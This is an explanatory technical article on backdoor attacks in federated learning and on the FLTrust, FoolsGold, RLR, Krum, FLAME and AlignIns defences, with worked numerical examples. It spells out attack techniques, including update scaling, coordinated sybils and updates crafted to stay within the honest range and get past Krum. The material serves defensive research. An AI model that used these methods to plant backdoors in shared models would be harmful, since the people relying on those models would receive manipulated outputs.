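# FLTrust, FoolsGold and RLR: distance-based and sign-based defences against backdoors in federated learning

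## How federated learning works and how a backdoor gets in

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the method at Google for data such as photographs and typed messages, which are often too private or too bulky to upload. Google now uses it for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, also mention credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank and a drug-discovery project involving more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

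Because the data never leave their owners, the server cannot check what a participant trained on. An attacker who controls a participant can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer on certain inputs and work normally on the rest. FoolsGold, RLR (short for "robust learning rate") and FLTrust, all published between 2018 and 2020, are three methods for combining the participants' changes in a way meant to keep backdoors out of the shared model.

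### One training round

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round t, the server picks some participants, called clients, at random and sends them the current model parameters wₜ, the numbers (often millions) that determine what the model does. Each selected client k trains the model on its own nₖ examples, usually for a few passes, then sends the server its update Δₖ, which is its new parameters minus wₜ.

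The server turns these updates into one change of the global model by an aggregation rule. The standard rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which weights each client by its number of training examples. For m selected clients:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + … + nₘΔₘ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the model moves along the average update. With η = 1, the new model is the weighted average of the clients' models. The server then sends wₜ₊₁ to a new selection of clients, and the next round begins.

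A dishonest client can inflate its weight nₖ by copying its own data. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, therefore gives every client the same weight, and the examples below do the same.

An update is a vector, a list with one number for each parameter. For a model with two parameters, an update might be (3, −4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which measures how large a change the client proposes. Its direction is the proportion between the entries, here three units up on the first parameter for every four down on the second. Each entry also has a sign, positive for the first parameter and negative for the second. Training determines the length, direction and signs of an honest client's update, but a malicious client can choose them freely because the server cannot verify that any training took place.

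### What a backdoor is and how researchers measure it

*Backdoor attacks and defense mechanisms in federated learning* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a backdoor attack with traffic signs. An attacker adds a yellow square to the corner of some training images and relabels them "speed limit". A model trained on the mixture classifies ordinary signs correctly but classifies any sign with a yellow square as a speed limit. The square is the trigger, the pattern in an input that activates the backdoor.

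A trigger can also be something that already appears in ordinary photographs. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to label green cars as birds, so an attacker doesn't have to alter a photograph of a green car to set off the backdoor. Their malicious client mixed 20 backdoor images into each training batch of 64, so that the model learned the false label without losing its ability to classify other images.

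Researchers evaluate a backdoor attack with two measures. Attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen test inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rates from different papers are not strictly comparable because the chosen inputs differ. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three held-out photographs, whereas other researchers stamp a pattern on a whole class of test images.

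High main-task accuracy is no evidence that a model is free of backdoors. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020) point out in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* that a test set without triggers never activates the backdoor. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes an experiment in which every client was malicious and the server used FLTrust. Accuracy on clean data was still 96.48%, compared with 97.62% without an attack, while the backdoor worked on 50.20% of the attacker's inputs. A defence can also raise accuracy while barely reducing the attack success rate. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of network-intrusion detection, reports that replacing FedAvg with FLTrust raised accuracy from 0.739 to 0.911 but lowered the attack success rate only from 0.95 to 0.93.

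Even a larger test set can miss a backdoor, because attackers can choose inputs that few test sets contain. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) built backdoors on such rare inputs, for example making a model label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. They also proved that detecting a backdoor in a given model is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists expect none to exist.

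In an untargeted attack, unlike a backdoor attack, the malicious clients try to make the model bad at everything or to keep training from converging. A server with a validation set will detect this fairly quickly because accuracy falls. Many robust aggregation rules grew out of work on this threat, including Krum, which selects an update close to its neighbours, and the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value for each parameter. Researchers call such rules Byzantine-robust, after the distributed computing term for participants that may send anything. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that the rules protect convergence but not the integrity of the model, since training can converge to a model that contains a backdoor.

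### How averaging dilutes an attack, and how scaling restores it

Suppose ten clients take part in a round with equal weights and η = 1, and one of them is malicious. The model is nearly trained, so the nine honest updates are small and roughly cancel. To install the backdoor, the attacker needs to move the two parameters by (3, −4). If the malicious client sends that update, the average is about (0.3, −0.4), one tenth of the required step. Honest training in the following rounds tends to undo even this small change.

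To counter this, the attacker multiplies its update by ten and sends (30, −40). The server divides by ten, so the model moves by (3, −4). This is the scaling attack, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues call model replacement because the global model ends up almost equal to the attacker's own.

The factor by which the attacker must scale its update depends on the server's formula for combining updates. In the image test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, ten of 100 clients took part in each round, but the server divided the sum of their updates by 100, so the attacker had to scale by 100. If the server had averaged the ten updates, a factor of 10 would have been enough. An attacker who does not know the formula can raise the factor each round and test the global model for the backdoor.

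One scaled update from one client in one round raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without affecting main-task accuracy. The rate then declined gradually as honest clients kept training. Without scaling, the same client failed to introduce the backdoor. When the attacker could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of the clients with scaling was as effective as controlling 20% without it. Scaling works best near the end of training, when the honest updates cancel each other most completely. This is a mild restriction, because operators often keep updating a model long after it has converged.

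### Norm clipping with noise

A scaled update is conspicuously long. The simplest reply is therefore to limit length. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, studied norm clipping, in which the server chooses a limit M and shrinks every longer update to that length without turning it:

clipped Δₖ = Δₖ / max(1, ‖Δₖ‖ / M)

Here ‖Δₖ‖ is the length of the update. If it is below M, the divisor is 1 and the update stays the same. The server then averages the clipped updates and, in the fuller version of the defence, adds a little Gaussian noise to every parameter. This step is borrowed from differential privacy, a technique that hides each person's contribution with random noise. Sun and colleagues used much less noise than privacy would require, because they wanted only to disturb the backdoor.

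Sun and colleagues tested the defence on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round, one of them malicious. The attacker knew the limit M and kept its updates within it. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor and barely affected main-task accuracy, which is plausible because nine tenths of the honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. A limit of 5 did not stop the backdoor, although adding noise then helped. The defence therefore depends on choosing M well, and they give no method for doing so.

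Results vary more on other data. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro used clipping to reduce the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 90% to 26%. A tighter clipping limit and added noise reduced it to 16%. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still succeeded roughly 60% to 70% of the time after clipping.

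In the numerical example, clipping limits the scaled update but not the unscaled one. With M = 5, the server shrinks the scaled update (30, −40) from length 50 to length 5, which gives (3, −4), and after averaging the model moves by only (0.3, −0.4). But the unscaled update (3, −4) already has length 5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. An attacker who sends it every round moves the model by (0.3, −0.4) each time, which would add up to the full (3, −4) after ten rounds if honest training undid none of it. In practice honest training undoes some of it, so the attacker has to keep sending the update.

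Dao and colleagues measured both cases on CIFAR-10 with a fixed trigger pattern and a tenth of the clients malicious. Against a scaled attack in a single round, clipping cut the attack success rate from 99.4% to 0.0%. When the malicious clients instead sent unscaled updates whenever the server selected them, over 300 rounds, clipping lowered the rate only from 58.2% to 48.9%. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, the success rate of repeated attacks rose with clipping, from 65.2% to 66.9%. Clipping worked better on CIFAR-10 when the attacker split the trigger into fragments and gave different clients different fragments, lowering the rate from 37.8% to 9.5%, although this attack was already the weakest of the five compared.

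The repeated attack is probably also more likely than model replacement. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls it realistic because it needs no special access to the training process, and calls model replacement less realistic in practice. A defence that only handles long updates therefore does not solve the main problem. FoolsGold, RLR and FLTrust all use information other than length.

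### Sybils and uneven data

An attacker who cannot make one update larger can send more updates by running several clients, called sybils, towards the same goal, for instance through accounts opened under false names. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) showed that two sybils can be enough. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and then added sybils that held 1s labelled as 7s. One sybil made the model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s. Two sybils raised this to 96.2%, while accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

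Testing accuracy on each digit separately would have exposed this attack, since it has no trigger and accuracy on ordinary 1s fell to zero. Only one honest client held any 1s, so two sybils outweighed all the honest evidence about that digit. Even eighty more honest clients with other digits would have made little difference.

How the data are spread over the clients therefore matters a great deal. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples come from the same distribution, and non-IID when the distribution differs between clients. McMahan and colleagues made both versions from MNIST, a collection of digit images. For the IID version, they shuffled the images and gave 600 to each of 100 clients. For the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit and dealt them out in blocks, so that most clients had images of only two digits. Real users' data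 are normally non-IID, because people write, type and photograph different things.

Experimenters often simulate this unevenness by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution. The smaller the distribution's parameter α, the more uneven the mixes. Dao and colleagues found values from 0.2 to 0.9 in earlier papers, so two experiments labelled "non-IID" may differ considerably in difficulty. FEMNIST doesn't require choosing α, because each client is one real writer.

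Honest clients send similar updates when their data is IID, but their updates diverge when it is non-IID. An honest client with rare examples may then look more anomalous to a defence than a careful attacker does.

### Distance, angle and sign

The server can measure how similar two updates are using Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the updates, calculated by subtracting one from the other and taking the length of the result. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, calculated by multiplying the updates entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the two updates' lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction.

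The vectors a = (3, −4) and b = (4, −3) both have length 5. Their difference is (−1, −1), so the Euclidean distance between them is √2, or about 1.41. Their dot product is 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96. If an attacker multiplies b by ten, it becomes (40, −30) and its distance to a rises to about 45.2, but the cosine similarity is still 0.96 and the signs are still plus and minus.

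Fung and colleagues chose cosine similarity for FoolsGold because, they argue, a sybil can freely change the length of its update to look different from its partners, but cannot change the direction much without weakening the attack. Honest clients' updates also differ in length for harmless reasons, such as a different local learning rate. However, cosine similarity cannot detect a scaled update, so a rule that relies on it must deal with length separately or leave that to another defence.

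Krum and related older defences use the Euclidean distances between clients' updates. With FoolsGold, the server compares the directions of clients' updates throughout training and gives less weight to clients whose updates are similar. With RLR, the server counts the positive and negative signs in the clients' updates for each parameter and reverses the step for that parameter if the clients disagree too much. With FLTrust, the server compares the direction of each client's update with the direction of one it computes itself on a small clean dataset.

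## Filtering by Euclidean distance: Krum and its successors

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) designed Krum for training across many machines, some of which may crash, miscalculate or be controlled by an attacker. They first proved that no weighted average of the machines' updates is safe, because a single malicious machine that knows the other updates can cancel them and move the model by any vector.

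The server therefore has to leave some updates out. Two malicious clients can defeat a server that keeps only the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose the model has one parameter, eight honest clients send 0, and two malicious clients send 10 and 90. The sum is 10² + 90² = 8,200 for an honest update and 8 × 10² + 80² = 7,200 for the update of 10, so the server chooses 10. The sum of squared distances is always smallest at the average, and the attacker sends the 90 only to move the average of all ten updates to 10.

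### Krum's score and Multi-Krum

Krum removes the influence of remote updates by counting only near neighbours. If n clients take part and the server assumes that f of them are malicious, the score of client i is

s(i) = sum of ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates Δⱼ nearest to Δᵢ

The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With n = 10 and f = 2, each score counts only the six nearest neighbours. In the example above, each honest client now scores 0, the client that sent 10 scores 600, and the client that sent 90 scores 46,900.

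Krum scores each client on its distances to only the n − f − 2 nearest others so that an attacker cannot inflate honest clients' scores with remote updates. Each client has n − 1 others to compare with, so its score leaves out the f + 1 farthest. At most f clients are malicious, so an honest client always leaves out at least one other honest client. Any malicious update that counts towards its score is therefore no farther away than some honest one. Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2. Its convergence theorem also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, with a small spread compared with the length of the true gradient.

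Krum keeps one update per round, which wastes the work of every other honest client. Blanchard and colleagues therefore proposed choosing an update with Krum, removing it, and scoring the rest again until m updates have been chosen, then averaging those m updates. Their proof for this version requires n − m to be greater than 2f + 2, so with 100 clients and f = 10 the server can average at most 77 updates. They also mentioned a version that needs less computation, which calculates the scores once and averages the m updates with the lowest scores, but they left its proof open.

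Most people now use "Multi-Krum" to mean the version that needs less computation. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave what they believe is the first proof of its robustness and noted that practitioners clearly prefer it to Krum. Their bound is best at m = n − f, where the server drops the f updates with the worst scores and averages the rest. The examples below use this setting.

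### Ten clients and three sybils

Suppose seven honest clients each send an update of length 1, all at right angles to each other. Three sybils all send the same update, also of length 1 and at right angles to every honest update. The server correctly sets f = 3, and n = 10 satisfies Krum's condition that n > 2f + 2 = 8. Krum therefore scores each update by its distances to its five nearest neighbours.

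The squared distance between two updates of length 1 at right angles is 1² + 1² = 2. An honest client is at this squared distance from every other client, so its score over its five nearest neighbours is 5 × 2 = 10. A sybil's five nearest neighbours are two partners at distance 0 and three honest clients, so its score is 0 + 0 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

With Krum, the server applies only a sybil's update. Multi-Krum has to drop three clients, and because all seven honest clients are tied for the worst score, it drops three of them. The sybils' update then has a weight of 3/7 (0.43) in the average, compared with 3/10 under plain averaging. Here the filter strengthens the attack and discards everything that three honest clients had learned.

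Counting one more neighbour, as Bareilles and colleagues do, changes the scores to 12 and 8 but not the outcome. The outcome would change if the honest updates were close enough together. Let h be the squared distance between any two honest updates and s the squared distance between an honest update and a sybil's. When h is smaller than s, an honest client scores 5h and a sybil scores 3s, so the server picks an honest client only if h is less than three fifths of s. If the honest updates all point in roughly the same direction, so that h is 0.2 while s is still 2, an honest client scores 1 and a sybil scores 6, and Multi-Krum drops exactly the three sybils.

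Distance filters therefore assume that honest clients' updates lie close together and farther from the attacker's. This assumption is reasonable when all the machines draw data from one shared dataset. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that it contradicts the purpose of federated learning, in which each client has its own data. Exact right angles are a simplification, but updates from clients with images of different digits can be fairly close to perpendicular. So can updates from clients with similar data late in training, when the updates are mostly random noise, because random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost at right angles.

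Fung and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same geometry: FoolsGold penalises the closeness that Krum rewards.

### Small changes in a large model

An attacker can exploit Euclidean distance without sybils. The distance adds up the differences across all parameters, so a large difference in a few of them can go unnoticed in the total.

Suppose two honest updates to a model with one million parameters typically differ by 0.001 on each parameter. Their squared distance is 1,000,000 × 0.001² = 1. An attacker then shifts 100 parameters of an ordinary-looking update by 0.05, fifty times the usual difference. On average this adds 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 to the squared distance, which raises the distance from 1 to about 1.12. The change would have little effect on the filter, though whether 100 parameters are enough for a given backdoor depends on the model.

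*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) generalises this argument: in high dimensions, Euclidean distance cannot distinguish a small disagreement on every parameter from a large one on a single parameter. It proposes Bulyan, which uses Krum to select a set of updates and then combines them parameter by parameter, leaving out extreme values on each. This limits what an attacker can do to any single parameter. However, Bulyan requires n to be at least 4f + 3, so fewer than a quarter of the clients may be malicious.

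Backdoor attacks are particularly hard to detect by Euclidean distance. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) point out in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* that a malicious client must plant the backdoor while keeping the model accurate on ordinary inputs. The parameters that matter for the main task tend to have large values, and they dominate the length of both honest and malicious updates. Near convergence all updates are short, so their lengths differ even less.

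### Staying within the honest range

Honest updates always differ somewhat, and an attacker can use those differences to avoid being filtered out. Bareilles and colleagues constructed a one-parameter example with ten clients and f = 3. Four honest clients send 0, three honest clients send −1, and three malicious clients send 0.99. Krum's scores are about 1.96 for the clients at 0, 2.94 for the malicious clients and 3 for the honest clients at −1. The malicious clients score lower than the honest clients at −1 because they are slightly closer to 0. Multi-Krum therefore drops the three honest clients at −1 and keeps all the malicious ones. The honest average is −0.43, but the server moves the model by +0.42.

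Krum would have chosen a client at 0 here. To be chosen, an attacker has to move towards the centre of the honest updates, but this still leaves room for a large backdoor component. In the ten-client example, the seven honest updates are at a squared distance of 2 from each other, but only 6/7, about 0.86, from their average. Suppose one malicious client sends this average plus a backdoor component of length 1 at right angles to all the honest updates, and the other two malicious clients send updates that are far away. The first client's squared distance to each honest client is 1.86, and its score is 9.3. An honest client now has one neighbour at 1.86 and four at 2, which gives 9.9. The server therefore picks the malicious update, although its backdoor component is as long as an entire honest update.

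This attacker has to know the honest average. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes how to estimate it by computing the mean and spread of each parameter across a few corrupted clients. One client then sends an update slightly off the mean, which was enough to get past Krum in the experiments. The estimate should be less accurate when the corrupted clients' data differ from everyone else's.

If Krum selects a malicious update, it does not dilute that update by averaging it with others, so the attacker does not need to scale it up. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore argue that backdoor attacks are much easier against Krum than against plain averaging.

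### FLAME: clustering, clipping and noise

Later filters compare directions as well as distances. In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) observe that a malicious update may differ from honest ones in direction, in length, or too little in either to help detect it. Their defence has a separate step for each case. They assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the clients and knows exactly how the defence works.

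In each round the server proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, between every pair of clients. The published pseudocode does this for the clients' whole models and not for their updates. Since all the models start from the same global model, the angles between them are usually small.
2. It groups the clients with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense groups of points and labels the rest as outliers. The smallest permitted cluster is n/2 + 1 clients, so there can be only one. The server discards everyone outside it.
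3. It measures the length of all n updates, including those it has just discarded, and takes the median as the clipping limit S. It clips the remaining updates to S and averages them with equal weights.
4. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = λS to every parameter of the new global model.

FLAME's unusual cluster size counters an attack on older defences, which sorted updates into a fixed number of groups, typically two, and discarded the smaller one. An attacker can plant as many different backdoors as there are groups, so that at least one is likely to be grouped with the honest clients. Nguyen and colleagues show a case in which some malicious clients insert a backdoor, others send random models, and a standard two-group method puts the backdoored models in the same group as the honest ones. Dividing the clients into two groups also removes honest clients when nobody is attacking.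 FLAME doesn't need to know how many backdoors there are because it only identifies the majority.

The median gives a way to choose the limit for norm clipping, which Sun and colleagues had left open. If fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the median length of all the updates lies between the lengths of the shortest and longest honest updates. It also falls as honest updates become shorter during training, whereas a fixed limit that suits the early rounds would be too high later.

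Noise is for the malicious updates that pass the first three steps. Nguyen and colleagues accept that there will be some, since an attacker controls both the direction and the length of its update. They set the noise factor by a formula from differential privacy:

λ = (1/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

Smaller values of ε and δ mean a stronger guarantee. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, which are common choices in privacy work, λ is about 4.8. The noise on each parameter would then typically be several times as large as the length of a whole clipped update, which would ruin the model. A practical λ has to be far smaller, and the guarantee weakens in proportion. Nguyen and colleagues give a formal proof only for linear models and rely on experiments for neural networks.

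They also say that FLAME makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. This is hard to reconcile with the clustering step, which works only if more than half of the clients form one dense group. In the ten-client example, the honest clients are as far from each other as from the sybils, so HDBSCAN has no honest majority cluster to find. If it admits all ten clients, clipping changes nothing because every update has length 1, and only the noise counters the sybils' 3/10 share of the average.

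### AlignIns: direction and signs

Xu and colleagues criticise comparing updates in pairs because it becomes unreliable when data are non-IID. In their filter, AlignIns, the server compares each update with two common reference points instead.

One of these is the current global model, with parameter vector wₜ. The server computes the cosine similarity between wₜ and client i's update Δᵢ, which is positive if the update moves the parameters further in the direction of wₜ and negative if it moves them back. Xu and colleagues observe that malicious clients tend to have similar values, which differ from those of honest clients. This pattern is empirical, and the geometry does not force an attacker to follow it.

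The other reference point is the sign that most clients' updates have for each parameter. The server takes the largest entries of client i's update, by default the top 30%, and calculates the share whose sign matches the majority. For example, if an update has ten entries and two of its three largest match, the share is 2/3. Xu and colleagues leave out the smaller entries because a large network has many unimportant parameters whose signs are close to random.

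Each client now has two numbers. For each number, the server subtracts the median over all clients and divides by the standard deviation. It discards any client for which either result is above 1 or below −1. Suppose eight honest clients have sign shares of 0.60, 0.62, 0.63, 0.64, 0.65, 0.66, 0.68 and 0.70, and two malicious clients have 0.85 and 0.87. The median is 0.655 and the standard deviation about 0.09, so the server discards only the two malicious clients. Without the malicious clients, the standard deviation would be only 0.03, and the server would discard the honest clients at 0.60, 0.68 and 0.70. The default setting can therefore exclude honest clients even in a round without an attack. A wider limit would keep them but also let more malicious updates through.

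Finally, the server clips the surviving updates to their median length and averages them. Xu and colleagues use only the survivors' median because they expect most survivors to be honest, which would make it more trustworthy. In FLAME, Nguyen and colleagues instead take the median over all clients, including the discarded ones, to keep the limit within the honest range even if the filter has removed honest clients by mistake. FLAME's choice seems safer because it depends only on an honest majority, not on the filter having worked.

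AlignIns depends heavily on clipping. When Xu and colleagues tested its components separately on non-IID photographs, the attack success rate was 47% with only the two direction tests and 1.7% with clipping added. The direction tests are therefore weaker than the full method's results suggest.

The sign vote does not help in the ten-client example if each honest client changes only one parameter, which no other client changes, and the sybils all change another. No clients' signs conflict, so every client agrees with the vote to the same extent. Only the comparison with the global model could then separate the sybils from the honest clients, and whether it does depends on the global model's direction.

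### How many malicious clients each filter tolerates

With 100 clients in a round, Krum's condition allows up to 48 malicious clients, FLAME's up to 49 and Bulyan's up to 24. The robustness proof for AlignIns requires that fewer than a third of the clients are malicious and that the filter keeps enough clients.

These limits apply to the clients selected in each round, not to all registered clients. If 20 of 100 registered clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, four or more of the ten will be malicious in about 11% of rounds. Krum's guarantee with f = 3 does not hold in those rounds, and one such round may be enough for an attacker to insert a backdoor.

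Krum and Multi-Krum also require the server to set f, the assumed number of malicious clients, in advance, although it cannot count them. FLAME and AlignIns don't need this number, but they still assume that most clients are honest. Fung and colleagues consider any assumption about the proportion of honest clients unrealistic, because an attacker can keep adding sybils.

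## FoolsGold: giving less weight to clients that resemble each other

Fung and colleagues expect sybils' updates to resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do, because sybils share a goal while honest clients each train on their own data. With FoolsGold, the server reduces a client's weight if its updates closely resemble another client's. FoolsGold doesn't need an estimate of how many clients are malicious, and an attacker gains nothing by adding sybils that resemble the existing ones.

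In the ten-client example, where Multi-Krum strengthened the attack, FoolsGold gives every honest client full weight and the sybils none. The honest updates have a cosine similarity of 0 to each other, and the sybils' updates have a similarity of 1.

FoolsGold requires each class to appear in the data of at least one honest client. If no honest client has images of the digit 1, the model can learn about 1s only from the attacker. The server must also see each client's update separately, so FoolsGold does not work with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

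### Measuring similarity

If clients computed each update from all their data, sybils with the same data would send identical updates, which would be easy to detect. In practice clients train on small random batches, so even two sybils with the same data send different updates in any one round. FoolsGold therefore compares clients on their whole history. For each client i, the server adds up all the updates received so far:

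Hᵢ = sum of client i's updates from the first round to the current one

Random differences between the sybils' updates partly cancel in this sum, while the parts that serve their shared goal accumulate. Suppose each sybil's update consists of the same common part of length 1 and a random part of length 3, with the random parts at right angles to the common part and to each other. In a single round, the similarity between two sybils is 1² / (1² + 3²) = 0.1. After 100 rounds, the common parts add up to a length of 100, but the random parts only to about 30. The similarity is then 100² / (100² + 30²), or about 0.92.

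Keeping these histories takes memory and requires the server to recognise each client from one round to the next. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, a revised account by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2020), mentions "churners", sybils that leave and rejoin so that the server cannot connect their activity. A churner starts with an empty history each time it rejoins, whereas FoolsGold is meant for sybils that stay.

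Before comparing two histories, FoolsGold gives more weight to "indicative" parameters, which it identifies by their size in the output layer of the current global model. It does this because some parameters affect neither the model's accuracy nor the attack, and sybils could fill them with noise to look different from each other. In digit images, for example, the pixels near the edge are almost always black, so the parameters attached to them hardly matter. The server can either ignore parameters below a threshold or weight each one by its size. In both cases it normalises across classes so that no class dominates the comparison.

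Suppose two sybils each want to move an important parameter by 1. They send the updates (1, 2) and (1, −2), where the second parameter is irrelevant. The cosine similarity is (1 − 4) / 5 = −0.6, so the updates appear to oppose each other, but they add up to (2, 0), which is the full attack. If the server ignores the second parameter, their similarity is 1.

In a deep network, the server compares only the output layer, because the size of a parameter in an earlier layer is a poor indicator of its effect on the prediction. This leaves out most of the network. Choosing parameters by size may also miss some backdoors. For example, if the trigger is a white pixel in a corner that is normally black, the parameters attached to that pixel are likely to be small until the backdoor starts to work.

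The server then computes the weighted cosine similarity cᵢⱼ between the histories of every pair of clients i and j.

### Turning similarities into weights

For each client, the server finds the highest similarity to any other client:

vᵢ = the largest cᵢⱼ over all other clients j

FoolsGold uses each client's maximum similarity to any other client because one close match is enough to raise suspicion. An average could miss two nearly identical sybils among a hundred unrelated honest clients.

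An honest client may happen to resemble the sybils, especially if it holds data for the class they are attacking. The next step, which Fung and colleagues call pardoning, reduces the penalty for such a client:

if vⱼ > vᵢ, replace cᵢⱼ with cᵢⱼ · vᵢ / vⱼ

The server reduces client i's similarity to client j if j resembles another client more than it resembles i. It does not make this reduction for two clients that are each other's closest match, as two sybils usually are.

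*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) gives the condition in the same direction. With the opposite condition, vᵢ > vⱼ, pardoning would not change the weights. The server would leave client i's similarity to its closest match unchanged, because that match's own maximum similarity is at least vᵢ. It would raise some of client i's other similarities, but never above vᵢ.

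The server now subtracts each client's largest remaining similarity from 1 and divides the results by the highest among them:

αᵢ = 1 − the largest cᵢⱼ after pardoning

αᵢ ← αᵢ / (the largest α of any client)

After this rescaling, at least one client has an α of 1. Fung and colleagues justify this by assuming that at least one client is honest. Rescaling also prevents the server from slowing training when all clients are honest but somewhat similar. If every client's highest similarity is 0.6, every α is 0.4 before rescaling and 1 afterwards.

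Sybils are rarely identical, so they usually still have a small positive α. This would be enough for an attacker with many sybils. Fung and colleagues tested a case with 990 sybils and ten honest clients. If each sybil had a weight of 0.05, their weights would add up to 49.5, about five times the honest clients' total. The server therefore applies a logit function, which pushes low values down and high values up:

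αᵢ ← κ · (ln(αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ)) + 0.5)

FoolsGold then sets negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1. The parameter κ controls the function's steepness. With κ = 1, which Fung and colleagues used in their experiments, a client gets no weight if its rescaled value is below about 0.38 and full weight if it is above about 0.62. A value of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.5.

For other values of κ, the published formulas disagree. With κ = 2, the function above gives no weight below 0.38 and full weight from 0.5. The thresholds in the appendix to the 2018 version would instead be about 0.27 and 0.73. A larger κ narrows the range of partial weights under the first formula but widens it under the second.

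Finally, the server multiplies each client's current update by its weight and adds the results to the global model:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + … + αₘΔₘ

FoolsGold takes a weighted sum of the client updates, whereas FedAvg takes an average. Werthenbach and Pouwelse describe a version that first divides the weights by their total, which makes the result a weighted average.

### A case in which FoolsGold removes the sybils

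Suppose two honest clients, A and B, train with two sybils. The similarity is 0.1 between A and B, 0.95 between the two sybils, 0.3 between A and each sybil, and 0.1 between B and each sybil.

A's highest similarity is 0.3, to the sybils, but the sybils' similarity to each other is 0.95. Pardoning therefore reduces A's similarity to them from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.95, or about 0.09. A's highest similarity is now the 0.1 it shares with B. Because A's highest original similarity (0.3) was greater than B's (0.1), pardoning also reduces B's similarity to A from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.03. The sybils' similarity to each other remains 0.95.

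| Step | A | B | Each sybil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Highest after pardoning | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| One minus that value | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Rescaled | 0.93 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Logit with κ = 1 | 3.10 | infinite | −2.41 |
| Final weight | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The server applies the updates from A and B in full and ignores those from the sybils. A third sybil that resembled the first two would also get no weight.

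A would have full weight here even without pardoning. Pardoning matters more if A's similarity to each sybil is 0.7 instead of 0.3. It then raises A's rescaled value from 0.33 to 0.49 and its weight from 0 to about 0.46. A is an honest client but still loses more than half its influence.

### A case in which the sybils keep full weight

Suppose the similarity is 0.6 between any two honest clients, 0.7 between the sybils, and 0.5 between any honest client and any sybil. The sybils are still the most similar pair, as Fung and colleagues expect.

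Pardoning reduces an honest client's similarity to the sybils to about 0.43, but its highest similarity is still the 0.6 it shares with other honest clients. Subtracting each client's highest similarity from 1 gives 0.4 for honest clients and 0.3 for sybils, which rescaling turns into 1 and 0.75. Since 0.75 is above the 0.62 needed for full weight, the sybils get the same weight as honest clients, and FoolsGold does nothing to stop the attack.

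Without rescaling, the sybils' value of 0.3 would have given them a weight of 0. But the honest clients' value of 0.4 would have given them a weight of only 0.09, so the model would hardly have learned anything.

Rescaling makes a client's weight depend on how distinctive the other clients are. The limits below apply to a client's highest similarity after pardoning, with κ = 1. The first column gives the value for the most distinctive client.

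| Most distinctive client | Others have full weight up to | Others have no weight from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

When honest clients already resemble each other, the server therefore removes sybils only if they are almost identical, not just more similar than the honest clients.

If another client with a similarity of 0 to all the others joins the second example, the first row applies. The sybils then lose all their weight, but the weight of each original honest client falls to 0.09. The newcomer has far more influence than any other client, whether or not it is honest.

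### A lone attacker

A single malicious client has no partner to resemble. If honest clients are also dissimilar, FoolsGold gives the malicious client the same full weight as the honest ones and offers no protection.

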